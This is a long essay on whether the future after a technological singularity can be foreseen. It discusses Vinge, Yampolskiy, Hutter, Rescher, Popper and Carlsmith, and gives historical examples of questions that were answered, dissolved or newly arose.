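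In his reply, Vinge noted that most people he had talked to in the past doubted that anyone could build a mind equal to a human one, whereas the commentators objected most often to unknowability. He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He stood by his milder claim that progress would become harder to understand, though his intuition still favoured the strong version. He gave several reasons for this intuition and apologised that some depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, particularly on comparing them to networks of computers. This is an awkward way to defend the strong claim, because arguing from the nature of superhumans requires some of the knowledge that the claim rules out.

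Vinge had also become more sympathetic to Hanson's view over the previous five or ten years, partly because he thought the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might not be more intelligent than a person. He imagined a creature with extraordinarily good intuition. It would process vast amounts of information unconsciously, as people do on a smaller scale, and something quite like a human mind would make the final decisions. People might recognise what such a creature cared about even if they couldn't follow how it reached its conclusions.

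Hanson had asked Vinge to rebuke fans who treated the word "unknowable" as a reason to stop thinking. Vinge answered that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that if the transition were slow, doing so would be a matter of life and death. Hanson then held two weeks of open discussion on the Extropians mailing list, where he wrote that Vinge had mostly convinced him that "unknowable" was not meant literally.

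Vinge never quite gave up the idea that nobody can see beyond the event horizon. In a 2008 interview with David Orban, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, he said he was probably more inclined than most people to believe it, and he repeated his goldfish comparison.

### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

*Event Horizon Thesis* (steven0461, 2012), a page on a website for AI safety researchers, gives a shorter argument for unpredictability that doesn't rely on the goldfish. The argument is that if you could always predict what a superintelligence would do, you would be a superintelligence yourself. Since you aren't one, you can't always predict what it would do.

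A club chess player can't predict every move a grandmaster will make, because if he could, he could play those moves himself and would be as good as she is. But he can be nearly certain that she will beat him. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above her opponent can expect to score about 91 per cent of the points, and a player rated 800 points above can expect about 99 per cent. A wider gap in skill therefore makes the result easier for the weaker player to predict, even though the stronger player's moves become harder to predict.

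Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its developers didn't know which move it would make on a given turn. They could predict only that it would try to win. Yampolskiy calls this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty", a term borrowed from other writers, in which someone is less sure of an agent's actions and more sure of where they will lead.

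Predicting the result this way depends on knowing the aim. Everyone knows what a chess player is trying to do, and the rules don't change during the game. The steven0461 page likewise says that someone who can tell what a superintelligence will want can expect that it will probably get it, even without knowing how. The chess example is much less helpful if the goals are unknown.

Even then, someone may be able to recognise intelligent design and infer part of its purpose. Yampolskiy quotes a passage about people who find a giant alien machine. They don't know what it is for, but if they see superconducting cables, they can guess that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently. The guess is reasonable for makers with many different aims, because nearly any large project needs energy.

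Someone who knows the result may also not know what they most want to know. A beginner playing a grandmaster might care more about keeping his queen than about the final score, and knowing that he will lose doesn't let him predict when the grandmaster will take it. Yampolskiy similarly argues that an AI system could reach a desirable state of the world in infinitely many ways, most with bad side effects. People who correctly predicted that a machine would cure a disease might still be unable to predict what else it would do in the process.

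Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, turns the argument from superior minds into a formal proof. He argues that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. If a person could accurately predict the system's decisions, he reasons, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

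The proof shows only that no one can always predict a superintelligence, which would be true even if a person made just one mistake in a million predictions. Only a proof that people can never predict one would support the unknowability claim. Yampolskiy accepts that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical predictions that do better than chance.

It is also doubtful that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. A weak chess player could predict every move of a chess program that doesn't use random numbers by running a copy on an identical computer, but this wouldn't make her a better player. Yampolskiy could answer that she and her computer together are as strong as the program, but then his proof applies only to people without such help.

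The proof also isn't specific to superhuman machines. It applies equally to a club player predicting a grandmaster, and nobody thinks grandmasters make the future unknowable. Yampolskiy himself suggests estimating how surprising an agent will be by how much smarter it is than the person predicting it. On that view, surprise increases steadily with the gap in intelligence, and prediction doesn't suddenly stop working at any point.

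He also cites evidence that a process can be unpredictable in detail but predictable as a whole. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change step by step according to a fixed rule. For some rules there is no shortcut, so the only way to find the exact state after a million steps is to run every step. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that if they grouped the cells into blocks and ignored the details inside, a simpler rule could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of some of these systems. It is an open question whether a civilisation of superhuman minds would have such patterns, but the lack of a shortcut to the details doesn't rule them out.

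### Faster change and a shorter view

The argument from pace would apply even if people could understand everything they saw. Vinge based his expectation of very fast progress on a comparison with evolution. Most animals adapt only as fast as natural selection works. People can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster, and machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would open up a similar gap again. An argument about foresight needs one more premise:

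1. People can foresee only a certain amount of change, however long it takes to happen.
2. Change is getting faster.
3. So the number of years that people can foresee is falling.

Premise 1 is plausible for societies that changed slowly. A farmer in the year 1200 could be fairly confident that his great-grandson would work the same land with much the same tools. By the industrial age, nobody could be that confident about the next hundred years. *Re: The Singularity*, a mailing-list message from July 1998, observes that people in 1798 couldn't predict 1898, and that people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998.

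*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's illustration of what happens when change speeds up further. Computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Then machines of human ability take over, and each doubling of their speed halves the time they need for the next one. The doublings take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which adds up to four years. Yudkowsky later explained that he meant this to illustrate positive feedback and didn't consider it plausible.

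Suppose a forecaster can foresee three doublings. At the start these take 2, 1 and 0.5 years, so she can see 3.5 years ahead.

| Years since the start | Time to next doubling | How far ahead she can see | Year in which her view ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.75 years | 3.75 |
| 3 | 6 months | 10.5 months | 3.875 |
| 3.5 | 3 months | 5.25 months | 3.94 |
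| 3.75 | 1.5 months | 2.6 months | 3.97 |

After each doubling she can see seven-eighths of the way to year 4. Her view gets shorter gradually and never suddenly disappears before then. The latest date she can see also keeps moving forward.

She can't see past year 4, though, however much her forecasting improves. If she could foresee ten doublings, her view would cover all but about a thousandth of the remaining time and still stop short of year 4. This limit, which resembles Vinge's wall, comes from the assumption that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Real growth would have to slow down before then. If the doubling time stopped falling when it reached a month, she could always see three months ahead from then on.

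The argument therefore works only if doubling times keep shrinking, or at least if the growth rate jumps sharply. Under exponential growth with a doubling every two years, she could always see three doublings, or six years, ahead. World output now takes about 23 years to double, so three doublings take about 70. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, as could happen in the kind of jump Hanson considered, she could see only six weeks ahead. That would be an enormous loss, but spread over the years of the transition.

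Premise 1 is also too simple, because different things change at different speeds. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, no matter how often computing speed doubles. Max More argued in 1998 that even a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that work at their usual pace, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". If he was right, people could predict things that change slowly, perhaps including land ownership, further ahead than things that change quickly.

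Speed can make knowledge useless without making it impossible. The July 1998 message compared people who study a superintelligence to an old computer that tries to break codes made by a much newer one, which changes them every day. The old computer does break each code, but only after the code is out of date. That is little help to someone who has to act in time, but it matters to the unknowability claim, which denies that anyone can have the knowledge at all.

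### Whose horizon?

The forecaster in the table keeps the same abilities while everything around her speeds up. Alexander Chislenko preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because a horizon is relative to an observer. He wrote that the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had never had a useful model of how ideas and technology drive modern society. In his view, a future with smarter people and machines would confuse them about as much as the present does and would just change faster. But he thought large research organisations might eventually have better models of the whole system than anyone before them.

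Hutter, a computer scientist, compares two such observers. His "insiders" are software minds that take part in the singularity, and his "outsiders" are ordinary people who watch it. If insiders ran a thousand times faster than people, a year of their history would take less than nine hours. While an outsider spent a year watching a recording of one of those years, slowed to a speed she could follow, another thousand years of their history would pass.

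Hutter expects that outsiders will study recordings in slow motion for a while, falling further behind, until their equipment can no longer keep up. After that they could measure only coarse physical properties. They might not recognise what they were measuring as the work of intelligent beings, because data compressed as far as possible looks like random noise.

If the insiders' whole world speeds up with them, they won't notice any acceleration, except that the world outside seems to slow down. In Yudkowsky's illustration, each doubling takes two years of the machines' own time. An insider who can foresee three doublings can therefore always see six of her own years ahead, even when the outsider's view has shrunk to a few months.

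Hutter calls these scenarios caricatures. They depend on how much more intelligent than us the best possible minds would be. There is a limit to how well anyone can play noughts and crosses, and most adults have reached it. If people were close to a similar limit for intelligence in general, insiders would mainly be faster, and outsiders could understand the recordings as long as they could still make them. Hutter thinks it unlikely that people are that close.

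Vinge agreed in the mailing-list discussion that someone who became greater than human would more properly regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept his own word partly because "horizon" suggests that the same person continues the journey. An embryo of four cells grows into a child who in a sense still includes it, but "horizon" seemed to him the wrong word for such a large change. His point makes Hutter's insiders less reassuring, because even if they can see ahead perfectly well, it isn't clear that any of them would be us. A person who makes forecasts today is an outsider anyway, because she has to make them before the transition with the mind she has now.

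### What may stay predictable

Physical limits are probably the safest thing for a person today to predict. Nielsen gave the example of faster-than-light signals, which Einstein's theory makes very unlikely no matter who tries to send them. In 1982 two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states. People can therefore learn more about the limits of future technology without waiting for anyone to build it. Vinge had once suggested that after the singularity any goal might be attainable if people could state it and objectively measure success, but he accepted that Nielsen had found exceptions.

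These predictions are only as good as present-day physics. Yampolskiy quotes an argument that people in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, so we shouldn't assume we are the first to know the true laws of the universe. A limit may also apply only to one way of doing something. No chemist can turn lead into gold with chemical reagents, and presumably no superintelligence could either, but physicists have made tiny amounts of gold from lead in particle accelerators. And physical limits let us predict only what won't happen. We can infer from them that no ship will travel faster than light, but not whether anyone will want to travel.

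The effects of competition are the next safest to predict, provided there are competitors. Bostrom expected that if many independent agents existed, economics could be used to predict some of their behaviour. Hutter reasons that agents who want more computing power will tend to get it and spread, until they dominate their society and resources are scarce again, even if they were plentiful at first. This prediction doesn't depend on knowing what the first agents wanted. But Bostrom suspected that there might be only one dominant agent, and Hutter notes that a single powerful government could also prevent competition.

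Predicting the first superintelligence's broad aims requires knowing more about how people build it. Bostrom thought it would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, and from this he hypothesized that the future could settle in only a few directions. That hypothesis is less credible if such mistakes are likely. Yampolskiy holds that an AI system's final goals could be almost anything, but that all sufficiently intelligent systems would share some intermediate goals. If so, people may be able to predict that a superintelligence will gather resources even if they don't know its final goals.

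Particular acts are the hardest to predict, for the same reason that a club player can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Asking a new question seems to be such an act. Mathematicians may be confident that someone will eventually settle a famous conjecture, but they can't list the questions that person will ask along the way. Anyone who could would already have done part of the work. Karl Popper argued similarly about knowledge in general, saying that we can't know today what we will discover only tomorrow.

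## Can a question be foreseen before the concepts for it exist?

Julius Caesar could not have known whether his sword contained traces of tungsten. As the philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2009) points out in *The Reach of Ignorance*, Caesar was clever enough, but nobody yet had the concept. Chemists did not identify tungsten until the 1780s. Without the concept, Caesar could not have asked the question either. People today may likewise be unable to ask some of the questions of the future, even if technology advances slowly and no mind ever surpasses ours.

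### What people know and what they can ask

Rescher's theory of questions starts from a body of knowledge, K, which is everything that people accept at a given time, including their mistakes. K fixes a set of posable questions, Q(K), because people can pose a question only if they accept its presuppositions. When K changes, so does Q(K). In *Epistemology* (2003), Rescher says that researchers can discover a different answer to an old question, a question nobody had asked before, or a mistake in an old question that makes it pointless to keep asking it.

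In the 1880s physicists believed that light was a wave and that a wave needs something to travel in, so they supposed that a thin substance, the ether, filled all of space. The Earth goes round the Sun at about 30 kilometres a second, so it had to be moving through the ether. A round trip along the direction of the Earth's motion should then take light about one part in 200 million longer than a round trip of the same length across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference by splitting a beam of light, sending the two halves along paths at right angles, and comparing them when they returned. They found nothing close to the expected difference. In 1905 Albert Einstein published a theory that did not need the ether, and most physicists eventually gave it up.

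Physicists could ask both before and after this change whether light takes longer to travel along the Earth's motion than across it, and they now know that it doesn't. They never found out how fast the Earth moves through the ether. They dropped that question, along with all questions about what the ether was made of and how it worked. A new question is how much faster a clock runs on a navigation satellite than on the ground. In 1880 physicists believed that time passes at the same rate everywhere, and they would have blamed any difference on a faulty clock. Engineers now correct for a difference of about 38 millionths of a second a day.

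Caesar and the physicists of 1880 faced different obstacles. Caesar had no concept of tungsten. The physicists knew what clocks and orbits were, and lacked only the belief that time could pass at different rates. One of them could still have asked how we would notice if time passed faster in orbit, because a person can suppose something she doesn't believe. She can't suppose something she has no concept of, so missing concepts are the more serious obstacle to foresight.

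People sometimes disagree about whether a question has dissolved. In 1880 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond listed seven riddles of the universe, including the origin of consciousness and the freedom of the will. According to Rescher, the zoologist Ernst Haeckel replied that free will was an illusion and so posed no riddle, and that science had solved or could solve nearly all the others. Many of Haeckel's readers still considered free will an open question, and philosophers still argue about both it and consciousness.

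Q(K) also contains far more questions than anyone asks. Olsson and Westlund (2006), in *On the Role of the Research Agenda in Epistemic Change*, argue that a description of someone's state of knowledge is inadequate unless it includes her research agenda, the questions that are open for her. Two doctors who believe all the same things may study different diseases because they have different patients. Foreseeing the questions of a later age therefore requires knowing something about what people will care about, as well as what they will know.

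### Every answer leads to another question

Immanuel Kant wrote that "every answer given on principles of experience begets a fresh question". Nicholas Rescher calls this Kant's principle and applies it to science. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, each answer supplies a presupposition for at least one more open question. Once chemists knew that tungsten existed, they could ask at what temperature it melts. Once engineers knew that it melts at about 3,400 °C, higher than any other metal, they could ask whether it would make a good lamp filament.

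Kant's principle isn't true of every subject. Rescher himself mentions the 1995 Boston telephone directory, which has only so much in it to know. Even where the principle holds, the new questions may be trivial. Someone who learns that there is milk in the fridge can ask how much there is without any new concepts. The principle therefore gives reason to expect more questions, but not strange ones. The evidence for strange ones comes from past cases like the ether.

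The principle counts against the idea that a more advanced society would have fewer questions left. Rescher illustrates this with arithmetic. Suppose people have 100 questions and half are unsolved. Later they have 1,000, with a quarter unsolved, and later still 10,000, with an eighth unsolved. The unsolved share keeps falling, but the number of unsolved questions rises from 50 to 250 to 1,250. People in the future could have answered nearly everything we ask today and still have many more open questions than we do.

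An unanswered question isn't necessarily unanswerable, a distinction René van Woudenberg makes in a review of Rescher's *Ignorance*. In the 1830s, for example, the philosopher Auguste Comte cited the chemical composition of the stars as something people could never know. Within thirty years astronomers were working it out from dark lines in the spectrum of starlight. Comte could state the question with the concepts he had, but he couldn't imagine the method that would answer it. Some questions of the distant future may likewise be ones we can already state but can't answer without ideas we don't yet have.

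Rescher concludes from cases like Comte's that nobody can identify a scientific question and know that it will never be answered, because later scientists will use concepts that nobody has yet. Raleigh, in *What can we know about unanswerable questions?*, finds this fairly plausible but notices that Rescher contradicts himself. Rescher also claims that scientists will never be able to settle whether any permanently unanswerable questions exist, which identifies that very question as permanently unanswerable. Anyone who says confidently what future inquirers can never do runs a similar risk, because they are predicting what those inquirers' science will be like.

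### The man who predicted the wheel

The Romans had never thought of an electronic computer, so they could not predict how computers would affect the twenty-first-century economy. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes a passage in which Rescher gives this example. He adds that Aristotle, clever as he was, could not have thought about the problems of quantum electrodynamics, the modern theory of light and electrons.

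Karl Popper had already used a similar idea to argue against predicting history. His argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) runs:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Premise 2 is the controversial one. Popper considered a scientist, or a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results. If the scientist works out today what she will discover tomorrow, she has discovered it today. If she doesn't work it out, she hasn't predicted it. Popper thought the same was true of a whole society of scientists who share their results.

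The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre turned the argument into a story in *After Virtue* (1981) and credited Popper with the example. He had attended Popper's lectures as a student, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In the story, a man in the Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. His friend asks what a wheel is. The man describes a rim, a hub and spokes, then realises with dismay that nobody will invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

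Popper's conclusion holds only for people who try to predict their own discoveries. A mathematics teacher can predict many of the questions her pupils will ask next week, because she already has the concepts they are about to learn. Popper's conclusion also applies only to the content of discoveries. In 1965 Gordon Moore made the forecast about chips that is now called Moore's law, without knowing most of the inventions that would keep it true. Popper accepted that some social predictions were possible, such as what would happen to an economy under given conditions.

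MacIntyre's story is about having an idea, which is often easier than building the thing. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the hope of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". According to the account Raleigh repeats, Leo Szilard read about this the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He applied for a patent the following year, but nobody built a working reactor until 1942. During the eight or nine years in between, anyone who knew his idea could ask what atomic power would do to industry or war. Similarly, once the man in the Stone Age had the idea of a wheel, he could predict that people would make wheels and ask who would keep the paths smooth enough for them. I. J. Good also asked how to control an ultraintelligent machine decades before anyone was close to building one.

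The argument becomes almost trivial when applied to questions. If someone today states a question that people will ask in 2200, she has foreseen it, even though she thought of it early. She can't state a question and truthfully add that nobody has thought of it yet. Van Woudenberg discusses what Rescher calls vagrant predicates, descriptions such as "an idea that never occurs to anybody". Some idea must fit that description, but nobody can say which, because the idea would then have occurred to somebody. This limits what we can know, but it doesn't prevent a forecaster from foreseeing what people will ask.

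A question is harder to foresee when it is many conceptual steps away. A person who moves stones on rolling logs is only a step or two from the wheel and might get there by thinking. To get to quantum electrodynamics, Aristotle would have needed the concepts of an electron, a field and a quantum, which physicists arrived at through experiments that nobody in Athens could have done. Some steps also depend on luck. Louis Pasteur accidentally injected some chickens with a weakened culture of chicken cholera. They recovered, and when he later gave them a dose strong enough to kill an ordinary chicken, they stayed healthy. This led Pasteur, who had been studying the disease, to a new question about protection from it, and foreseeing that question would have required foreseeing the accident.

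### Degrees of specificity

Someone can know that there will be new questions without knowing what they are. Rescher explains how people can know that there are facts they don't know, without being able to name one, by comparing this to knowing that somebody is in the Library of Congress without knowing who. But there are several degrees between knowing that there will be new questions and knowing what they are. Suppose that a Stone Age woman who has never thought of a wheel drags stones on a sledge with nine other people.

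| What she foresees | Her forecast or question | Does she need the concept of a wheel? |
|---|---|---|
| New questions of some kind | "People will ask things that nobody asks now." | No |
| A field that will change | "They will ask new things about moving stones." | No |
| A need that an invention will serve | "One person will be able to move what now takes ten." | No |
| A question in general terms | "What will the other nine do then?" | No |
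| The question in full | "How many spokes should a wheel have?" | Yes |

Only the question about spokes requires the missing concept, so it is the only one that MacIntyre's story rules out. Similarly, a Roman could not have asked how to protect a password, but he could have asked what would happen to educated slaves if a machine did their masters' accounts. Aristotle had already remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves.

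The general questions are safer because they are less informative. Someone looking at a tree may be fairly sure that it is 25 feet tall, give or take five, and completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards. The second estimate won't help her decide whether the tree could hit her house if it fell. Similarly, people will almost certainly ask new questions, but nobody can prepare for them by knowing only that. The question about the other nine haulers is more useful. The group could discuss how to share food with people who no longer have work, and its conclusions would apply whether the new device turned out to be a wheel, a tame ox or a canal.

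A general question can still be mistaken. If carts need roads, the nine freed haulers may all be busy building them, and nobody will ask what to do with idle haulers. The forecast that one person will move what now takes ten matters only if people still want to move big stones. But these forecasts depend on fewer assumptions than a question about spokes does, and the woman can examine them herself.

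The chip industry has foreseen its own questions in some detail. From the 1990s it published roadmaps that extended up to fifteen years ahead and marked the requirements that no known manufacturing method could meet. Engineers could see which problems their successors would face before anyone knew how to solve them. This was possible because everyone expected chip makers to keep wanting smaller transistors. Such a list would have been much less reliable in a field whose aims were about to change.

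Vague questions also make it easy to claim success in hindsight. If someone in 1900 wondered how machines would affect family life, people could later say she had anticipated television, contraceptive pills or dating apps. A general question should count as foresight only if it rules something out, or at least leads someone to prepare for one thing rather than another.

### Concrete and sublime deference

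The philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how people today should regard successors who understand much more. He imagines people have copied human minds onto computers and enlarged them until each fills a fifty-floor building. Perhaps ten million of these minds spend a thousand years trying to understand everything people have ever tried to understand, including literature, economics and physics.

One attitude towards superintelligences is concrete deference, which is expecting them to answer our questions. These include how a minimum wage affects unemployment, which drugs work against cancer, how babies learn, and which beings are conscious. They also include which theory is true in population ethics, the part of ethics that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Someone with this attitude doesn't know the answers, but she believes she understands the questions. The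 other attitude is sublime deference, which is expecting superintelligences to think about things we can't conceive of. On this view, they differ from us as Einstein differs from a mouse, rather than as Einstein differs from Newton.

Carlsmith describes two ways our understanding could turn out to be limited. It may be incomplete, as it was for cavemen, who knew about rocks but not about electrons or galaxies. Or its concepts may need replacing. People in 1500 might have expected us to have worked out the best techniques of exorcism, and Aristotle might have expected a finished theory of the vegetative soul, which he thought enabled plants to feed, grow and reproduce. We can explain roughly what happens in the cases they had in mind, but we no longer think in those terms.

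He thinks both attitudes are warranted. We already know a lot about the world, and many of our concepts seem good. People kept using the concept of a rock after they learned what rocks are made of, so he doesn't expect better understanding to overturn everything. But he thinks people turn to philosophy when they are confused, and he expects many of its questions to be dropped or asked again in a radically different and better way. His examples include population ethics and consciousness.

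Carlsmith's historical examples look less extreme if we state the questions in general terms. A priest in 1500 might have asked which rite would drive the demon out of a particular man. Most doctors today would reject that question, but they still ask what will help a man who hears voices and can't sleep. Aristotle wanted to know why a plant grows and a stone doesn't, and botanists have worked on that question for centuries. If the priest and Aristotle had predicted that people would keep asking their questions, they would have been wrong about the specific versions but right about more general ones.

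Confusion about a question is also an unreliable sign that it will dissolve. Nineteenth-century chemists were puzzled that a chlorine atom seemed to weigh about 35.5 times as much as a hydrogen atom, when the figures for many other elements were close to whole numbers. They were as confused as the physicists who studied the ether, but their question survived almost unchanged. Answering it required a new concept, isotopes, which are heavier and lighter atoms of the same element. Chlorine is a mixture of them.

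It may be more useful to count the assumptions behind a question. "Will this drug shrink this tumour?" presupposes little except the drug and the tumour, and a doctor can check that both exist. "How many suffering hens are as bad as one suffering person?" presupposes that suffering comes in amounts, that these amounts can be compared between species, and that they add up. If any of those assumptions is wrong, the question may be abandoned, as questions about the ether were. Checking assumptions this way often shows which questions are at risk, though not what will replace them.

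### What a singularity would add

None of these arguments depends on a singularity. Rescher's theory is about ordinary science, Popper's is about ordinary history, and MacIntyre's story takes place in the Stone Age. Even if nobody ever builds a machine more capable than a person, people in 2200 will very probably ask questions that nobody today could state in full. The weaker conclusion about future questions requires only that people keep learning and sometimes change their concepts, not that technology is accelerating or that foresight fails at some particular point.

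A singularity might bring those changes within the lifetime of people alive today. How likely this is depends on how quickly machines would produce new understanding, rather than more data or goods. Rescher proposed that knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, exponential growth in information brings merely linear growth in knowledge, so each tenfold increase in information adds the same amount of knowledge.

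If information grew like the hyperbolic economy that became infinite in year 100, it would have increased about 10,000-fold by four days before the end. Under Rescher's law, knowledge would have gained only four equal steps, two of them in the last year. Nobody has measured knowledge precisely enough to confirm the law, and a single new concept, such as the quantum, can matter more than a library of data. But the law is a reason not to assume that a thousand times as much research would produce a thousand times as many new kinds of question.

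A singularity would also change who asks the questions. So far, every new scientific concept has come from a human mind, and other people have been able to learn it. Superhuman minds might have concepts that people can't acquire. Rescher defends a principle, which he names after the prophet Isaiah, that a weaker mind can't understand how a stronger one works. Van Woudenberg replies that understanding how a mind works is different from understanding what it produces. A weaker mind may be able to read a simple message that a stronger one has written in the sand. A beginner at chess can't follow how a grandmaster found her move, but he understands that she was asking how to win. Some questions of superhuman minds, especially the general ones, might be equally easy to understand, while others might need explanations too long for any person to follow.

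People would also no longer be the most advanced inquirers, and Popper's argument applies only to those who are. More advanced machines couldn't predict their own discoveries in full, but they might predict ours, as a teacher predicts what her pupils will ask. They might even tell us which of our questions are like the one about the ether, which people have to judge for themselves until such machines exist.

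## How have the questions people ask changed?

The questions of past centuries are easier to judge than today's, because historians can find out what became of them. People answered some, such as how to work out a ship's longitude at sea. Others dissolved when people rejected an assumption behind them. Others faded, meaning that people stopped asking them without answering them or finding a mistake in them. People also began to ask questions that nobody had asked before.

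### The Earth's speed through the ether

Nineteenth-century physicists wanted to know what the ether was made of and how fast the Earth moved through it. They thought it carried electric and magnetic forces as well as light, so its properties would have explained a large part of physics. It had to be stiff enough to carry very fast vibrations, yet planets moved through it without slowing down. Lord Kelvin compared it to cobbler's wax, which cracks under a hammer but lets a lead bullet sink through it over several months.

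In 1879 James Clerk Maxwell wrote to an American astronomer to ask whether timings of the eclipses of Jupiter's moons were accurate enough to reveal the solar system's speed through the ether. They weren't. After Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment also failed to show any motion, George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately suggested that moving objects shrink slightly in their direction of travel. The Earth would have to shrink by only about six centimetres to hide the effect. In 1905 Einstein published a theory that made the same predictions, and he called the ether superfluous.

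Physicists only gradually stopped asking how fast the Earth moves through the ether. The American physicist Dayton Miller was still reporting signs of this motion in the 1920s. Einstein said in 1920 that space in general relativity could be called an ether because it has physical properties, but that it made no sense to speak of it as moving. Even if physicists had gone back to using the word, the question about the Earth's speed would still have made no sense.

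### Signs of salvation

In 1592 the English clergyman William Perkins published *A Case of Conscience, the Greatest that Ever Was*, a book about how a person can know whether he is a child of God. Perkins, like other followers of John Calvin, believed that before creation God had chosen whom to save, and that nobody could change that choice. A believer could only look for signs that he had been chosen, such as sorrow for sin or a sincere wish for grace.

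For people who believed this, no question mattered more. Nehemiah Wallington, a London wood-turner, tried to kill himself several times as a young man because he feared he was damned. In Massachusetts the question also had political consequences. From 1631 only male church members could vote for the colony's government, and within a few years most churches admitted only people who could describe convincingly how God had changed them.

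Nobody ever found a reliable sign of who was saved, but the question came to matter less. In 1691 a new charter gave the vote in Massachusetts to men with enough property, whether or not they belonged to a church. Methodists taught that God offers salvation to everyone, and many people stopped believing in hell. In 1903 the main Presbyterian church in the northern United States, whose confession of faith taught predestination, added a statement about God's love for all mankind.

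The question no longer arose for people who rejected predestination. Others still accepted the doctrine but worried about it less, and some Calvinists still ask the question today. In Protestant societies as a whole, the question has become less common. No experiment like Michelson and Morley's counted against it, and a believer could say that people have merely forgotten the most important question.

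### The right of kings

Many people in seventeenth-century England thought that God had given kings their authority, and asked whether subjects could resist a king who ruled badly. Robert Filmer argued in *Patriarcha* that God had made Adam ruler over his descendants and that kings had inherited Adam's power. John Locke replied in 1689 that only one person could be Adam's heir and nobody knew who he was.

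The question was dangerous to answer. When Parliament's supporters put Charles I on trial in 1649, he denied that any court on earth could try a king, and they beheaded him. Forty years later James II fled the country, and Parliament gave the throne to William and Mary. Every clergyman had already sworn loyalty to James and now had to decide whether he could swear it to them while James was alive. About 400, including the Archbishop of Canterbury, refused and lost their posts.

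The question of which family God had appointed to rule has dissolved in Britain, because very few people there now believe that God appoints ruling families. The last direct Stuart claimant, a cardinal in Rome, died in 1807, and his heirs have not claimed the throne. Wars and acts of Parliament did at least as much as Locke's reasoning to dissolve the question. Many people gave up the belief in divine appointment only after living for decades under kings who ruled by Parliament's choice.

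### Human-caused climate change

Nobody in 1700 could have asked how much the Earth will warm if people keep burning coal, oil and gas, or who should pay to prevent it, because no one knew that air contains carbon dioxide or that the gas absorbs heat. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by five or six degrees, but he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. Regular measurements began in 1958, and the concentration has since risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420.

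By the late 1980s governments were also asking whether people were warming the planet, because rising seas and failed harvests could harm billions of people. They set up a panel of scientists to advise them, and in 2021 the panel called the human influence on warming unequivocal. That settles the question, but not how much more warming to expect or how to share the cost.

The question of whether people can change the climate is only partly new. In 1623 the settlers at Plymouth spent a day fasting and praying during a drought because they thought God might be punishing them for their conduct. They had no idea that smoke from their chimneys could also bring on bad weather. In the eighteenth century many American colonists believed they had made their winters milder by clearing forests.

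### What Americans call their biggest problem

Four cases can show that questions change, but they can't show how often. Since 1935 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans what their country's most important problem is. People answer in their own words, so they can name problems the pollsters never thought of. Unemployment was the leading answer for much of the 1930s, and war replaced it around 1940. The table gives later examples, and its shares from before 2000 are rounded.

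| Date | Leading answer | Share naming it |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | The Vietnam War | about 50% |
| Early 1974 | The energy crisis | about 45% |
| Autumn 1974 | The cost of living | about 80% |
| Late 1989 | Drugs | about 40% |
| October 2001 | Terrorism | 46% |
| February 2009 | Any economic problem | 86% |
| February 2019 | Government and its leaders | 35% |
| April 2020 | The coronavirus | 45% |
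| February 2024 | Immigration | 28% |

The leading answer can change within months, as it did in 1974, but few of the underlying concerns are new. An American of 1935 would have needed to be told where Vietnam was, but would have understood the other concerns fairly easily, having lived through the 1918 influenza epidemic, Prohibition and a long fight over immigration quotas.

Some concerns grow slowly rather than in a crisis. According to a Gallup report quoted in The Blaze (2019), the average share of Americans naming government as the country's most important problem was below 10 per cent in every year from 2001 to 2009. It was between 12 and 19 per cent from 2010 to 2016, then rose to 20 per cent in 2017 and 22 per cent in 2018.

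However, people can give the same answer with different questions in mind. The United States had no national unemployment insurance at the start of 1935, so someone who named unemployment then may have been asking how her family would eat. Someone who gave the same answer in 2009 may have been asking whether the government should rescue car makers. Gallup's figures are therefore better evidence of people's concerns than of their questions.

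They also come from one country. In 2025 Gallup put a similar question to about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), politics was the most common answer in the United States and only eight other countries. Taiwan was the only place where a significantly larger share of people named politics than in the United States.

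The wording of a question also affects the answers. Wallington's fear of hell would not have been a natural answer if he had been asked about his country's problems. Similarly, someone who thinks climate change is the greatest danger to the world might name something else when asked about the United States, where only a few per cent have named the environment in recent years.

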